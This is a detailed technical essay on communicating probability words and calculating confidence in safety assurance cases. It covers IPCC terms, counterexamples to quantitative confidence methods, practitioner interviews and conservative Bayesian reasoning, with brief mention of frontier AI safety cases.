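In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested how members of the public interpret the IPCC's probability words. Participants read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the intended probabilities. The experiment compared sentences containing only the word with sentences that also gave its numerical range. Participants' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, being too low for words such as "very likely" and too high for words such as "very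 unlikely". The estimates also varied with participants' political ideology and beliefs about climate change.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers' estimates were again too close to 50%. When the numerical range appeared beside the word, their estimates were closer to the IPCC's ranges, they distinguished better between the terms, and the differences between languages shrank.

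Some of the pull towards 50% may come from averaging. "Very likely" covers only the top tenth of the scale, so nearly every misreading falls below it. If nine readers answer 95% and one misunderstands the sentence and answers 5%, the mean is 86%, which is below the band even though nine of the ten read the word correctly. The benefit of printing the range doesn't depend on why people misread the word, and doing so adds only a few characters.

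Some writers use a scale without printing its ranges. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticizes an IPCC summary for policymakers for using the words without numbers. A table of definitions elsewhere in a document is a poor substitute, because readers who think they know what "likely" means have no reason to look it up.

Combining claims can magnify small misreadings. Suppose an engineer uses "very likely" to mean 95% and applies it to three independent subclaims, all of which are necessary. The probability that all three are true is about 86%. An assessor who reads each "very likely" as 80% gets about 51%. She may conclude that the system is about as likely to be unsafe as safe, even though she and the engineer agree on every word in the case.

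### Carrying a band through an argument

Even a reader who knows the bands exactly may have no word for the result of combining them. If "likely" means at least 66%, the Fréchet lower bound for three likely subclaims is 3 × 0.66 − 2, which is below zero, so the probability that all three are true could be zero. If the subclaims are independent, that probability is at least 0.66³, or about 29%. The IPCC's "likely" extends to 100%, so the parent claim could also be certain, and no single word describes a range from 0% to 100%, or even one from 29% to 100%.

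The table gives the lowest joint probability for several combinations and the strongest word on the IPCC's scale that applies without assuming independence. It includes "more likely than not", an additional IPCC term for probabilities above 50%.

| Subclaims, all of them necessary | Minimum, dependence unknown | Minimum, independent | Strongest guaranteed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 66% or more | 32% | 44% | None |
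| Three at 66% or more | 0% | 29% | None |
| Two at 90% or more | 80% | 81% | Likely |
| Three at 90% or more | 70% | 73% | Likely |
| Four at 90% or more | 60% | 66% | More likely than not |
| Ten at 99% or more | 90% | 90% | Very likely |

Independence makes little difference when the subclaims are nearly certain, but a large difference when they are merely likely.

ODNI's band for "likely" is 55% to 80%, so three independent likely subclaims have a joint probability between 17% (0.55³) and 51% (0.80³). The parent claim could therefore be "very unlikely", "unlikely" or a "roughly even chance", but under the weakest-link rule it would count as "likely".

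Replacing each band with its midpoint gives a single answer but adds information that the word didn't contain. The midpoint of the IPCC's "likely" is 83%, and three independent subclaims at 83% have a joint probability of 57%. Using the bottom of the band instead gives 29%, a difference due entirely to how the word is converted into a number.

Rounding to a word at every level loses information too. Suppose two very likely subclaims support one parent claim and two others support a second. Each parent has a probability of at least 80%, so the engineer calls it "likely". If another engineer then reads "likely" as at least 66% and combines the two parents, the minimum is 32%, whereas combining the four original subclaims would have given 60%. It is better to carry the numbers up the argument and choose a word only for the final result.

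The Joint Chiefs of Staff's report shows how favourable words about each stage of a plan can combine into a low overall probability. The Joint Chiefs wrote that the air operations, the airborne assault and the amphibious assault "should" each succeed under stated conditions, and that ultimate success also required an uprising or reinforcements. Suppose, for illustration, that each "should" meant an 80% chance, given success in the earlier stages, and that the uprising or reinforcements then had a 60% chance. The overall probability would be 0.8³ × 0.6, or about 31%. That is close to the three in ten that the officer later said he had meant, but a reader told that three stages "should" succeed could easily expect the plan to work.

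### From an expert's words to a belief function

Methods that calculate with belief functions need numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, but few experts think in these terms. *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* therefore asks experts what they decide about each claim at the bottom of the argument and how confident they are in that decision, then converts the two answers into a belief function. Cyra and Górski also let assessors answer in words, on linguistic scales for the decision and for confidence in it. An assessor might say that a claim is acceptable "with very high confidence". Functions convert these words into numbers for the calculation and the result back into words.

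"Confidence" here means how much of her belief the expert is willing to commit for or against the claim. She can therefore reject a claim with very high confidence, which would be a contradiction if confidence meant the probability that the claim was true.

The conversion depends on how one interprets the expert's decision. Suppose she places her decision at 0.9 on a scale from 0 (rejection) to 1 (acceptance), and her confidence at 0.8. In both readings below, belief and disbelief add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for uncertainty.

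- If the decision is the share of her committed belief that favours the claim, belief is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and disbelief is 0.08.
- If the decision is her overall probability for the claim, with the uncertainty split equally between true and false, belief is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and disbelief is 0.

The same answers imply some evidence against the claim in one reading and none in the other. The second reading also rules out some answers. A decision of 0.95 with confidence of 0.8 would require a belief of 0.85, which is more than the expert has committed in total, so someone would have to ask her to reconsider. Idmessaoud and colleagues use their own elicitation model for the conversion. A user of any such model should check which reading of the questions it uses, because experts will probably answer without thinking about the formula.

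### Cyra and Górski's experiment

Anyone who converts words into numbers also has to decide how far apart the words are. Cyra and Górski estimated these distances from people's judgements instead of choosing them arbitrarily. Graydon and Holloway describe the experiment, which also tested the method.

The participants were 31 master's students in three groups of about ten, and each group worked on a different kind of argument step. The students judged how strong the warrants were and chose weights for the premises. The experimenters then gave them assessments of the premises and asked how strongly these supported the conclusion. Students judged some conclusions twice with the same assessments so that the experimenters could measure how consistent each student was.

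When students repeated a judgement on a five-point linguistic scale, it differed from their first by 0.62 to 1.03 categories, depending on the kind of step. These are root-mean-square differences, which give more weight to large differences. For example, the value would be 0.62 if 38% of the judgements moved by one category and the rest stayed the same. The method's predictions differed from the students' judgements by 0.66 to 1.10 categories.

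The method's predictions differed from the students' judgements by about as much as the students' repeated judgements differed from their first ones, but the students' inconsistency doesn't fully explain the method's differences. A repeated judgement differs from the first because both contain random error, whereas the method's prediction has no random error of its own. If the students' errors are independent and equally large, a prediction of each student's settled opinion would miss a single judgement by only 0.62/√2 to 1.03/√2, or 0.44 to 0.73 of a category. The method's differences were about one and a half times as large.

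Graydon and Holloway call the results encouraging but give several reasons for caution. Cyra and Górski used the same data to set the method's parameters and to test it, so the method may fit these arguments better than new ones. They could have reduced this problem by setting the parameters on part of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating this with different parts, but their papers don't mention doing so. Students may judge arguments differently from experienced safety engineers, and five examples of each kind of step may not represent the arguments in real cases.

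A more serious limitation is that the experiment compared the method with people's opinions, not with the truth. If most people overrate a certain kind of argument, a method that reproduces their judgements will overrate it too. Near the top of the scale, a difference of even one category may decide whether an assessor accepts a claim.

### What structured elicitation can correct

In structured elicitation, a facilitator gives several experts the same precisely worded questions and records each expert's estimates and reasons separately. The experts then compare their reasons and may revise their estimates. Some procedures also test the experts on questions whose answers the facilitator already knows.

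A facilitator can keep vague words from hiding disagreement by asking experts for a number, or for a word with its range printed beside it. Kent's board agreed on "serious possibility" even though one member meant 20% and another 80%. The facilitator's question must also specify the event, the conditions and the period, or the experts will give precise answers to different questions.

The facilitator can also separate probability from context and severity. Kent worried that an analyst who wrote "improbable" for an important event with a 30% chance would sound more dismissive than he intended. Conversely, an engineer may avoid "improbable" for a remote hazard because the accident would be terrible. If the facilitator asks separately how probable the accident is and how bad it would be, the expert doesn't have to express both in one word. Readers may still let the severity influence them, so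 the final report should print the probability too.

Words are too coarse for most safety claims about rare failures. Probabilities of 99% and 99.9999% are both "virtually certain" on the IPCC's scale, although the chance of failure is 10,000 times greater in the first case. For a press that makes 1,000 strokes a day, a 1% chance of failure per stroke means about ten failures a day, while a one-in-a-million chance means one in almost three years. ODNI's scale stops at 99%. Asking experts for numbers avoids the shared label, but it doesn't help them tell one in 100,000 from one in a million by intuition. For such claims, the facilitator can ask about parts of the problem that experts know better, such as how often a sensor fails and how often its back-up fails at the same time.

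Experts may also be poorly calibrated. An expert is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which she gives a probability of 80% turn out to be true. Calibration alone doesn't make her useful, since someone who answers 50% to every question on a test where half the statements are true is perfectly calibrated. Training and feedback can help. A CIA review of Friedman's book describes a forecasting contest that US intelligence began sponsoring in 2011 and ended after two years because one kind of participant was clearly winning. The winners had all been trained in basic numerical probability, but they also had other things in common, and forecasters of political events get answers within months, so the contest doesn't show that the training caused their success.

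Safety engineers get much less feedback. Suppose an expert assigns 99.9% to each of 100 independent claims, but only 99% of such claims are true. She has underestimated the chance of error tenfold, yet there is a 37% chance that all 100 claims are true. Few experts will ever learn the truth about 100 safety claims of the same kind. Test questions with known answers can reveal overconfidence at 80% or 90%, but using them to support a judgment of 99.9% requires assuming that an expert who is accurate at those lower levels is also accurate at 99.9%.

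Elicitation is least able to help when an estimate is more precise than the knowledge behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the Bay of Pigs with the Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after launch. Engineers had serious doubts about how the shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Here the numbers made it easier to disregard a warning given in words. A facilitator can record such doubts by asking for a range and the reasons behind it, but only testing the seals in the cold could have resolved them.

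Friedman nevertheless argues that explicit probabilities make decision-makers more cautious when lives are at stake. One of his examples shows that they can also be hard to use. In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers for the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95% and the agency's deputy director about 60%, while teams assigned to argue the sceptical case gave figures as low as 30% or 40%. Obama said the discussion produced "not more certainty but more confusion". With numbers, the advisers could see a disagreement that "probably" could have hidden, but they didn't know how to resolve it. Averaging the 95% and a sceptical 35% would have given 65% without explaining why people who had studied the same compound differed by 60 percentage points.

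## Tests of calculated confidence: counterexamples, experiments and practice

Careful elicitation improves the numbers used in a calculation, but the rule that combines them can still produce a misleading result. Graydon and Holloway looked for such results in twelve techniques from fifteen papers, and published their work as a 2016 report for NASA and a 2017 journal version. Five of the techniques used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related methods, and one used weighted averages.

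### What a counterexample can prove

Most of the papers supported their technique with a worked example in which it gave a plausible result. This is weak evidence, because a technique that always produced "high confidence" would look just as good in an example about a well-supported system. Graydon and Holloway therefore looked for counterexamples, in which reasonable inputs lead to an implausible result. They first tried to reproduce each published example, then changed some of the evidence. They kept the original rules and weights where they could, so that nobody could dismiss the result as a misuse of the technique.

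They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. They could not test the other three, because two of the papers had no reproducible worked example and the example in the third was too unclear to vary.

A counterexample proves that a technique sometimes gives a bad answer, so high calculated confidence isn't enough by itself to justify putting a system into service. The counterexample doesn't show how often the technique fails, and Graydon and Holloway say they are not disputing the underlying theories of probability. A technique might fail in unusual cases and still do better than reviewers relying on judgement alone, but its proponents would have to demonstrate this with experiments or historical data.

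Counterexamples also depend on someone's judgement that a result is implausible, and that judgement may be mistaken. In one counterexample to Cyra and Górski's method, a system has 20 hazards. The assessors are certain that four are under control, have very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about three. The method gives very low confidence that the system is safe, which Graydon and Holloway find implausible. On the method's scale, very high confidence is 0.8 and high confidence is 0.6, so the product for all 20 hazards, before the method's own adjustments, is 0.8¹³ × 0.6³, or about 1%. If the figures were probabilities of independent claims, a very low result would be correct.

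A second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the same method also reports very low confidence when the assessors are certain about 19 hazards but have almost no evidence about the twentieth. This system needs a single investigation and the previous one needs somewhat better evidence about most of its hazards, but the results don't distinguish them.

### One bad hazard among twenty

The most common kind of counterexample, which Graydon and Holloway found for six techniques, is masking, in which good evidence for some claims hides missing or contrary evidence for others. Their main example uses the method of Ayoub and colleagues, which averages over hazards. The system has 21 hazards, and formal proofs, each with a sufficiency of 0.8, show that engineers have eliminated 20 of them. If someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, that proof would show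 nothing about the system, and its sufficiency would fall to 0.05. The sufficiency of the whole argument would fall only from 0.801 to 0.765, because with 21 equal weights, a drop of 0.75 for one hazard lowers the average by 0.75/21, or about 0.04.

Other techniques react in much the same way.

| Technique | What goes wrong | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | One of 21 hazards occurs far more often in service than the case allows | 0.801 | 0.777 |
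| Yamamoto (scale from −2 to 2) | The engineer responsible for one of ten hazards thinks it is probably not under control | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| Zeng and colleagues (belief in "very high confidence") | Confidence in one of four safety requirements is very low | 0.988 | 0.973 |
| Denney, Pai and Habli (most probable level) | An airspeed probe on which the system depends fails too often | High | Medium |

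Masking also occurs with the modified version of Dempster's rule that Zeng and colleagues use, so it isn't limited to averages. In practice, someone may use a high result to justify ignoring a failed test. The test may have failed for a harmless reason, such as a misread requirement, but engineers have to investigate to know that.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They reply that in Assurance 2.0, assessors judge the soundness of the argument before they calculate anything. The assessors would not accept a subclaim with very low confidence as true. The claims above it would then be false or unsupported, and the assessment would stop until engineers had corrected the case.

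This works for the hazard whose proof had failed. It works less well for a subclaim that is only moderately weak, because the assessors may accept it. Suppose a system has 20 hazards and the assessors are 99% confident that each of 19 is under control. The next table shows how their average confidence changes with their confidence about the last one, alongside the highest possible probability that all 20 are under control.

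| Confidence about the last hazard | Average over 20 hazards | Highest possible probability that all are under control |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0% | 99% |
| 90% | 98.6% | 90% |
| 80% | 98.1% | 80% |
| 50% | 96.6% | 50% |
| 5% | 94.3% | 5% |

The soundness check removes the bottom row and probably the one above it. Whether it removes the others depends on the threshold for counting a subclaim as true, which Bloomfield and Rushby don't state as a number. Their standard of indefeasibility is demanding, but some of their worked examples include subclaims at 80%. If 80% is enough, the method can report 98% for a system that has at least a 20% chance of an uncontrolled hazard. Raising the threshold to 99% would almost close this gap.

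They also point out that logic cannot describe a subclaim as true but less certain than the rest, and they expect the probabilities to reveal such subclaims. These show up only in the individual probabilities, so an assessor who reports the average in their place should also give the lowest one. The product rule, which Bloomfield and Rushby keep as a supplement, is more sensitive than the average. If the hazards are independent, the product falls from 82% to 66% when confidence about the last hazard drops from 99% to 80%.

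### Splitting one subclaim into ten

Analysts have some freedom in how they divide dangerous states into hazards. One team may list "the press starts with its guard open" as a single hazard, and another may list it separately for each operating mode. If the machine and the evidence are the same, this choice should have little effect on confidence in safety, but Graydon and Holloway found three techniques in which it has a large effect. In Yamamoto's method, a system with ten hazards, one of them doubtful, scored 1.85, or "strongly satisfied". When they redefined the nine well-controlled hazards as one, the score fell to 1.25, or "satisfied".

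They report a much larger effect for the method of Ayoub and colleagues, where merging 19 of the 21 hazards reduces the sufficiency from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure appears to be a slip, because it comes from dividing the total for the three remaining hazards by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555. The corrected figure still shows that the choice of hazards matters, but it no longer supports their conclusion that merging the hazards makes an acceptable argument unacceptable. They based that conclusion on a very high uncertainty of 0.868, which the same slip produced, and the corrected value is about 0.075.

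Bloomfield and Rushby restate the problem with two subclaims, one at 95% and one at 50%. The average is 72.5%. If ten smaller subclaims at 95% replace the first one, the average becomes

(10 × 0.95 + 0.50) / 11 = 0.909.

Confidence has risen by 18 percentage points although nobody has learned anything. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the example contrived. They argue that such a case usually divides naturally into subclaims, and that where there is a choice of how to divide it, confidence in the subclaims will change with the division. If engineers split a test campaign into ten parts, for instance, each part gives less confidence than the whole campaign.

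The test campaign is a poor comparison because it divides the evidence for a claim, not the claim itself. Suppose the original subclaim covers ten hazards and has a probability of 95%. The subclaim implies that all ten hazards are under control, so each of the ten narrower claims must have a probability of at least 95%. To keep the equal-weight average at 72.5%, each would need a probability of about 75%, which is impossible.

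Bloomfield and Rushby's own model gives a better answer. Its weights are shares of the total concern, so an engineer who splits a subclaim should also split its weight. If the ten narrower claims share the original weight of one half, the average stays at 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway noticed that whenever the papers gave weights for an argument over hazards, the weights were equal, although hazards differ in how likely they are to cause accidents and how bad those accidents are. The papers offered no other guidance on choosing weights.

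Even with correct weights, averaging is wrong if the system is safe only when both original subclaims are true. In that case, the probability that the system is safe can't exceed 50%, no matter how one divides the first subclaim.

### When the hazard list hardly matters

Zhao and colleagues convert each step of an assurance case into a Toulmin argument and build a Bayesian network for it from a standard pattern. Their example is the case for "System S is safe", whose premise is that engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The network also includes whether the hazard list is complete and six groups of possible defeaters, such as human and environmental factors. Graydon and Holloway varied only the confidence that the list was complete. The table compares their results with those of Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, which multiplies confidence in the premise (90% here) by confidence that the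 list is complete.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao and colleagues' network | Confidence in safety, product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% | 0.09% |

An assessor who is almost certain that the list is incomplete would thus still be 86% confident that the system is safe. The reason lies in one of the network's tables. If the list is incomplete and someone could obtain the missing information, the premises still have an 80% probability of being adequate. In every other case their probability of being adequate is 100%. If c is the confidence that the list is complete and p the probability that the missing information is obtainable, confidence in safety is

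0.9 × [1 − 0.2 × p × (1 − c)].

No value of c can bring this below 72%. The published results correspond to p = 0.2, although the listed inputs give 85%. With 85%, the last result would be about 75% instead of 86%, still implausibly high. Zhao and colleagues called the table "very arbitrary" and said that experts and stakeholders should discuss it in practice. The counterexample is therefore mainly evidence against using a standard table without examining it, and only weak evidence against Bayesian networks in general.

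Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would reject the argument in the last row as unsound, because nobody could accept a sideclaim as true with so little confidence in it. (They quote the figure as 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and so get 0.009% for the top claim.) They consider the product rule's results appropriate. The rule does take the hazard list into account, but 0.09% isn't a good estimate of the probability of safety either. It is only the minimum that the argument supports, because the system may cope with hazards that nobody listed. Hafver and colleagues' formula gives about 50% for the same inputs, which here means that nobody knows whether the system is safe.

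The middle row is a more useful test of the reply. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a result for a sideclaim held with 85% confidence and don't object to that level, so an argument can apparently pass the soundness check with a 15% chance that its hazard list is incomplete. Assessors would then have to use the 76.5% figure to decide whether to accept the system.

### Networks copied from the argument

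Denney, Pai and Habli also build a Bayesian network from an assurance case. Each source of uncertainty has a node, and the arrows follow the argument up to its top claim. Confidence at each node is a probability distribution over the method's five levels, and the mean for a parent claim is the weighted average of the means below it.

Graydon and Holloway tested an example in which an aircraft system depends on a pitot probe, which measures airspeed. The paper containing the example didn't print the weights, so they inferred them by trial and error. Their reconstruction matched the published distribution for the top claim to within about 0.3 percentage points. The probe's reliability had a quarter of the total weight. When they changed the evidence so that the probe was known to fail too often, the most probable level of confidence fell only from "high" to "medium". Whether the evidence and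 the claim concerned the same context had only an eighth of the weight, so the claim might have been accepted even if the evidence came from an entirely different system.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that Denney, Pai and Habli derive the network automatically from the argument, and the argument doesn't record how the subclaims depend on each other. The network has an arrow from each subclaim to its parent, but none between the subclaims or from a common cause. It is therefore more complicated than a simple formula but not much more informative.

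In the earlier example of two programs on a shared computer, the claims about processor time and memory both rely on the kernel. Suppose engineers discover that one program can write into the other's memory. In a network copied from the argument, confidence in the claim about processor time stays at 95%. In the hand-drawn network with a node for the kernel, the discovery lowers the probability that the kernel is sound from 95% to about 19%, and confidence in the claim about processor time falls to about 35%, which gives the engineers a reason to check that claim again.

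A Bayesian network drawn directly, rather than copied from an argument, can still omit a dependence that matters. The manual of the SERENE project, which used Bayesian networks to assess safety, has a pattern with one node for the frequency of failures and another for their severity. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities, but paired them differently. The worst failure has a severity of 10⁹ in both systems, but it contributes 1 to the expected loss in the system where its frequency is 10⁻⁹ and a million in the one where its frequency is 10⁻³. The network gives both systems the same safety distribution because it doesn't record which severity goes with which frequency.

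### What experts expect of a technique

Only two of the twelve techniques came with empirical evidence. Cyra and Górski's experiment compared their method with students' opinions, not with the truth. Nair and colleagues' technique grades the evidence in an assurance case through a series of checklist questions. They showed 21 safety experts a presentation about it and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of safety evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

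These answers are expectations, since the experts had no data on whether assessments made with the method were more accurate than others, and Graydon and Holloway doubt that anyone could judge this from a presentation. Survey participants may also give the answers they think researchers want, and the papers mention no precautions against this. Nair and colleagues picked some participants themselves and recruited others through LinkedIn.

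The method's own checklist is a reason to be cautious about the favourable answers. An assessor uses it to judge a hazard log by answering whether the log's checker is independent of its writer, whether the manager they report to is identified, whether records show who took part in hazard workshops, and whether there is information on their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers who work independently, have attended the workshops and are notoriously incompetent. An assessor could answer "absolutely" to all four questions, including the last, because a long record of incompetence is also information on competence. The method would then assign very high confidence to their hazard log.

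Nair and colleagues also appealed to the mathematical properties of their combination rule. For example, if all the premises have the same grade, the conclusion gets that grade too. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't single out one rule. Suppose the belief that a premise deserves the grade "high" is 0.4 for one premise and 0.8 for another. Taking the lower figure gives 0.4 for the conclusion, and taking the mean gives 0.6. Both rules have the properties that Nair and colleagues list, so those properties can't show which rule, if either, gives accurate results.

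### What practitioners use

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. The interviewees averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, and the car industry was the best represented. All 19 had used some form of review to gain confidence in a case, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system.

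Thirteen of the 19 participants had a negative opinion of quantitative methods. Some doubted that the methods gave trustworthy results and feared that managers would trust a number simply because numbers are reliable elsewhere in engineering. Others thought an assurance case contains too much uncertain and varied information to reduce to a single figure. One participant expected that a regulator who heard "86% confidence" would ask for proof, and that the company might struggle to defend the mathematics. Another doubted that people who understand their own processes well can express that understanding as a number.

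Ten participants mentioned that results are hard to interpret. Diemert and colleagues illustrate the problem with a calculated confidence of 0.82. If further work raises this to 0.87, a project manager still doesn't know whether the system is ready, unless someone has decided what figure is high enough. Graydon and Holloway had similarly complained that few of the papers they examined explained how to get from the result to a decision.

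Thirteen of the 19 practitioners also named extra work as an obstacle to assessing confidence by one method or another. By Diemert and colleagues' count, the method of Idmessaoud and colleagues requires four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each parent claim. Diemert and colleagues mention one industrial case with about 500 nodes. If 300 were bottom claims and 200 were parent claims, the assessors would need to supply 1,800 numbers. The method of Nair and colleagues requires at least 51 diagram elements for each citation of evidence, so 40 citations would require more than 2,000.

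The interviews show that practitioners rarely use these methods, but are weak evidence of how well the methods work. Eleven of the 13 people with a negative opinion knew of the methods but had never applied them to a real system, and another had not heard of them before the interview. Two interviewees had used a method; one was favourable and the other's opinion was unclear. The researchers recruited participants from their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession.

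Participants also had doubts about the alternatives. One thought that engineers rely too much on peer review, and others said they had no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case. But one participant's company had found defeaters useful. It had written safety cases for several releases of a product before it first searched for defeaters systematically. The search revealed about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, about 12 of which engineers could not easily fix. A list of specific problems is easier to verify than a percentage, although it doesn't show how many problems remain.

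### What a good validation study would measure

In 2024, eight years after the NASA report, Diemert and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to confirm that the methods are trustworthy. Graydon and Holloway had suggested three lines of research. The first is repeatability, which means that several assessors who apply a technique to the same argument should get similar results. Repeatability is necessary but not sufficient, since a technique that always reported "medium" would be perfectly repeatable.

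A second study would test whether the result depends on how the argument is written. Several teams would each write an assurance case from the same information about a system. If the cases were all acceptable but the technique gave them very different results, it would be measuring the teams' choices more than the safety of the system. Such a study would expose the problem of giving equal weights to arbitrarily chosen hazards.

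The most important test of calculated confidence is whether systems with higher values have fewer accidents and incidents. This is hard to test because companies usually keep their safety cases confidential and accidents are rare. Suppose researchers obtained 100 cases for which a technique had reported 99.9% confidence and 100 for which it had reported 99.99%, and both figures were exactly right. If the systems were independent, there would still be about a 90% chance that all 200 were safe, in which case the study would find no difference between the groups.

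Researchers could get results sooner by testing claims whose truth they already know. They could plant faults in programs, or gaps in hazard lists, and give assessors the resulting assurance cases mixed with sound ones. Some assessors would use the technique and others would not, but all would have the same amount of time. Researchers would measure how often each group accepted a faulty case or rejected a sound one, and whether about 90% of the claims given 90% confidence were true. They would have to set the weights and the acceptance rule beforehand and use cases other than those used to develop the technique. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so good results would not guarantee that the technique works in service.

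The same experiment could measure the harm that Graydon and Holloway feared most. Some cases could include a failed test along with enough favourable evidence to keep the calculated confidence high. Researchers would record how many assessors in each group asked for an investigation of the failure. If those who saw the high figure asked less often, the technique would have made the assessment worse, even if its probabilities were well calibrated on average.

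## How much confidence a decision needs, and what frontier AI safety cases report

Whether a calculated confidence of 87% is enough depends on what happens if the claim is false. A 13% chance that a factory press miscounts its finished parts may lead to some scrap metal, but the same chance that the press sometimes starts with its guard open may lead to an operator losing a hand.

### Assurance levels

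Safety standards grade systems by the harm a failure could do. From most to least demanding, DO-178C has Levels A to E for aircraft software, IEC 61508 has SIL 4 to SIL 1 for programmable electronic systems in general, and ISO 26262 has ASIL D to ASIL A for cars. Higher levels require more evidence or more rigorous methods, which cost more.

Testing alone cannot support the strongest claims. A catastrophic failure of a commercial aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the service life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which implies a failure rate of no more than about one per billion hours. If an assessor knows only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. Establishing even a 50% chance of a billion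 hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years.

An assurance level doesn't necessarily specify how confident an assessor should be that a system meets it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that IEC 61508 attaches failure probabilities to its levels but doesn't address confidence in them. An assessor who is 70% sure that a controller meets SIL 3 and another who is 99% sure could both write "SIL 3". British safety practice already required risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and a British study group on nuclear safety considered also requiring assessors to be as confident as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted this rule when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

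When Steve Barrett and colleagues published *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* in 2025, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, had no standard for how much assurance was enough, so each had to decide for itself.

### How a 1% doubt can dominate

Bishop and colleagues examine a shortcut that engineers sometimes take when they need to claim that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The engineer gathers evidence for a much stronger claim, such as fewer than one in 100,000. Once she is highly confident of the stronger claim, she treats the weaker one as certain. She can then use a single number in the safety case for the whole plant.

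To find out when the shortcut works, suppose she has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure on demand is at most y, and says nothing more about her beliefs. The probability of failure on the next demand is then an average over everything she considers possible. The average is highest if the system fails with probability exactly y whenever her claim is true, and on every demand whenever it is false. The worst-case probability is therefore

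(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If an engineer has 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001, and failure is assumed certain if that claim is wrong, the overall failure probability is at most 0.00099 + 0.01, or about 0.011. The 1% doubt contributes about ten times as much as the claim. Strengthening the claim to one failure in a million demands would still leave the total just over 0.010, so the engineer would do better to reduce the doubt.

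The formula also gives the confidence she needs to guarantee a probability of failure no higher than 0.001.

| Claim about the probability of failure on demand | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 100% |
| Below 0.0005 | 99.95% |
| Below 0.0001 | 99.91% |
| Exactly zero | 99.9% |

No claim, however strong, allows a doubt greater than the target itself.

This problem arose in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its software-based protection system was originally required to have a failure probability of no more than 0.0001 per demand, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 0.001 would be enough, partly because there was a simpler hardware back-up, about which engineers could make a stronger claim. According to Bishop and colleagues, some of the discussion seemed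 to follow the shortcut of treating 0.001 as true because people were reasonably confident of 0.0001. By the formula, they would have needed 99.91% confidence in 0.0001, and nobody had established how confident the assessors were. Extensive testing later supported 0.001 with high confidence.

### What failure-free operation adds

The worst case assumes a 1% chance that the system fails on every demand, but a single successful test would rule out that possibility. Conservative Bayesian inference takes such tests into account. The assessor states a few beliefs held before testing, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the worst result after the tests.

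If the engineer with 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.001 sees 50 representative demands without a failure, the worst-case probability of failure falls from 0.011 to about 0.00107. The most worrying possibility is now a system that fails about once in 50 demands, because it fails often enough to matter and still has about a 35% chance of passing all 50 tests.

Further successes bring the worst case closer to 0.001 but never below it, because all the favourable belief is at exactly 0.001. Bishop and colleagues therefore let the expert add a probability that the system has no faults. They think real experts would find this easier to judge than a tiny failure rate, since a simple design and formal verification are reasons to believe the developers got everything right.

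Suppose the engineer gives this a probability of 50%, keeps her other belief, and sees 5,000 failure-free demands. The worst-case probability of failure is then about 0.000055, or one in 18,000. Bishop and colleagues' formula gives a lower figure, 0.000007, because it assumes that a faulty system probably fails on one demand in 1,000. Such a system would almost certainly have failed by now. A system that fails on one demand in 4,000 could more easily have passed every test, so the formula understates the worst case here.

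The same reasoning helps to explain how regulators can approve aircraft without 115,000 years of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby consider assessors who are 95% confident that a system has no critical faults and then see it run for n hours without failing. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the other 5%, the probability that it runs for another 10n hours without a critical failure is about 96%. For another n hours, the probability is nearly 99%, compared with 50% for an assessor who knows only that the system has run for n hours without failing.

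Most of that assurance comes from the prior of 95%, for which the assessors need good evidence from the design and its verification. At first, the assurance need only cover a few aircraft over a few months, and experience from those flights supports the next period. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might then be adequate.

The assessor has to allow separately for doubts about the test oracle or about how well the tests represent real use, as with the 2,995 tests in the earlier example.

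### The risk if the argument is wrong

Outside the worst case, a false claim doesn't always mean a system that fails every time. Bloomfield and Rushby give a more general formula, citing guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok).

P(ok) is the probability that the assurance argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is correct, and R(not ok) is the risk without the argument's support. Bishop and colleagues' bound is the special case where R(ok) = y and R(not ok) = 1.

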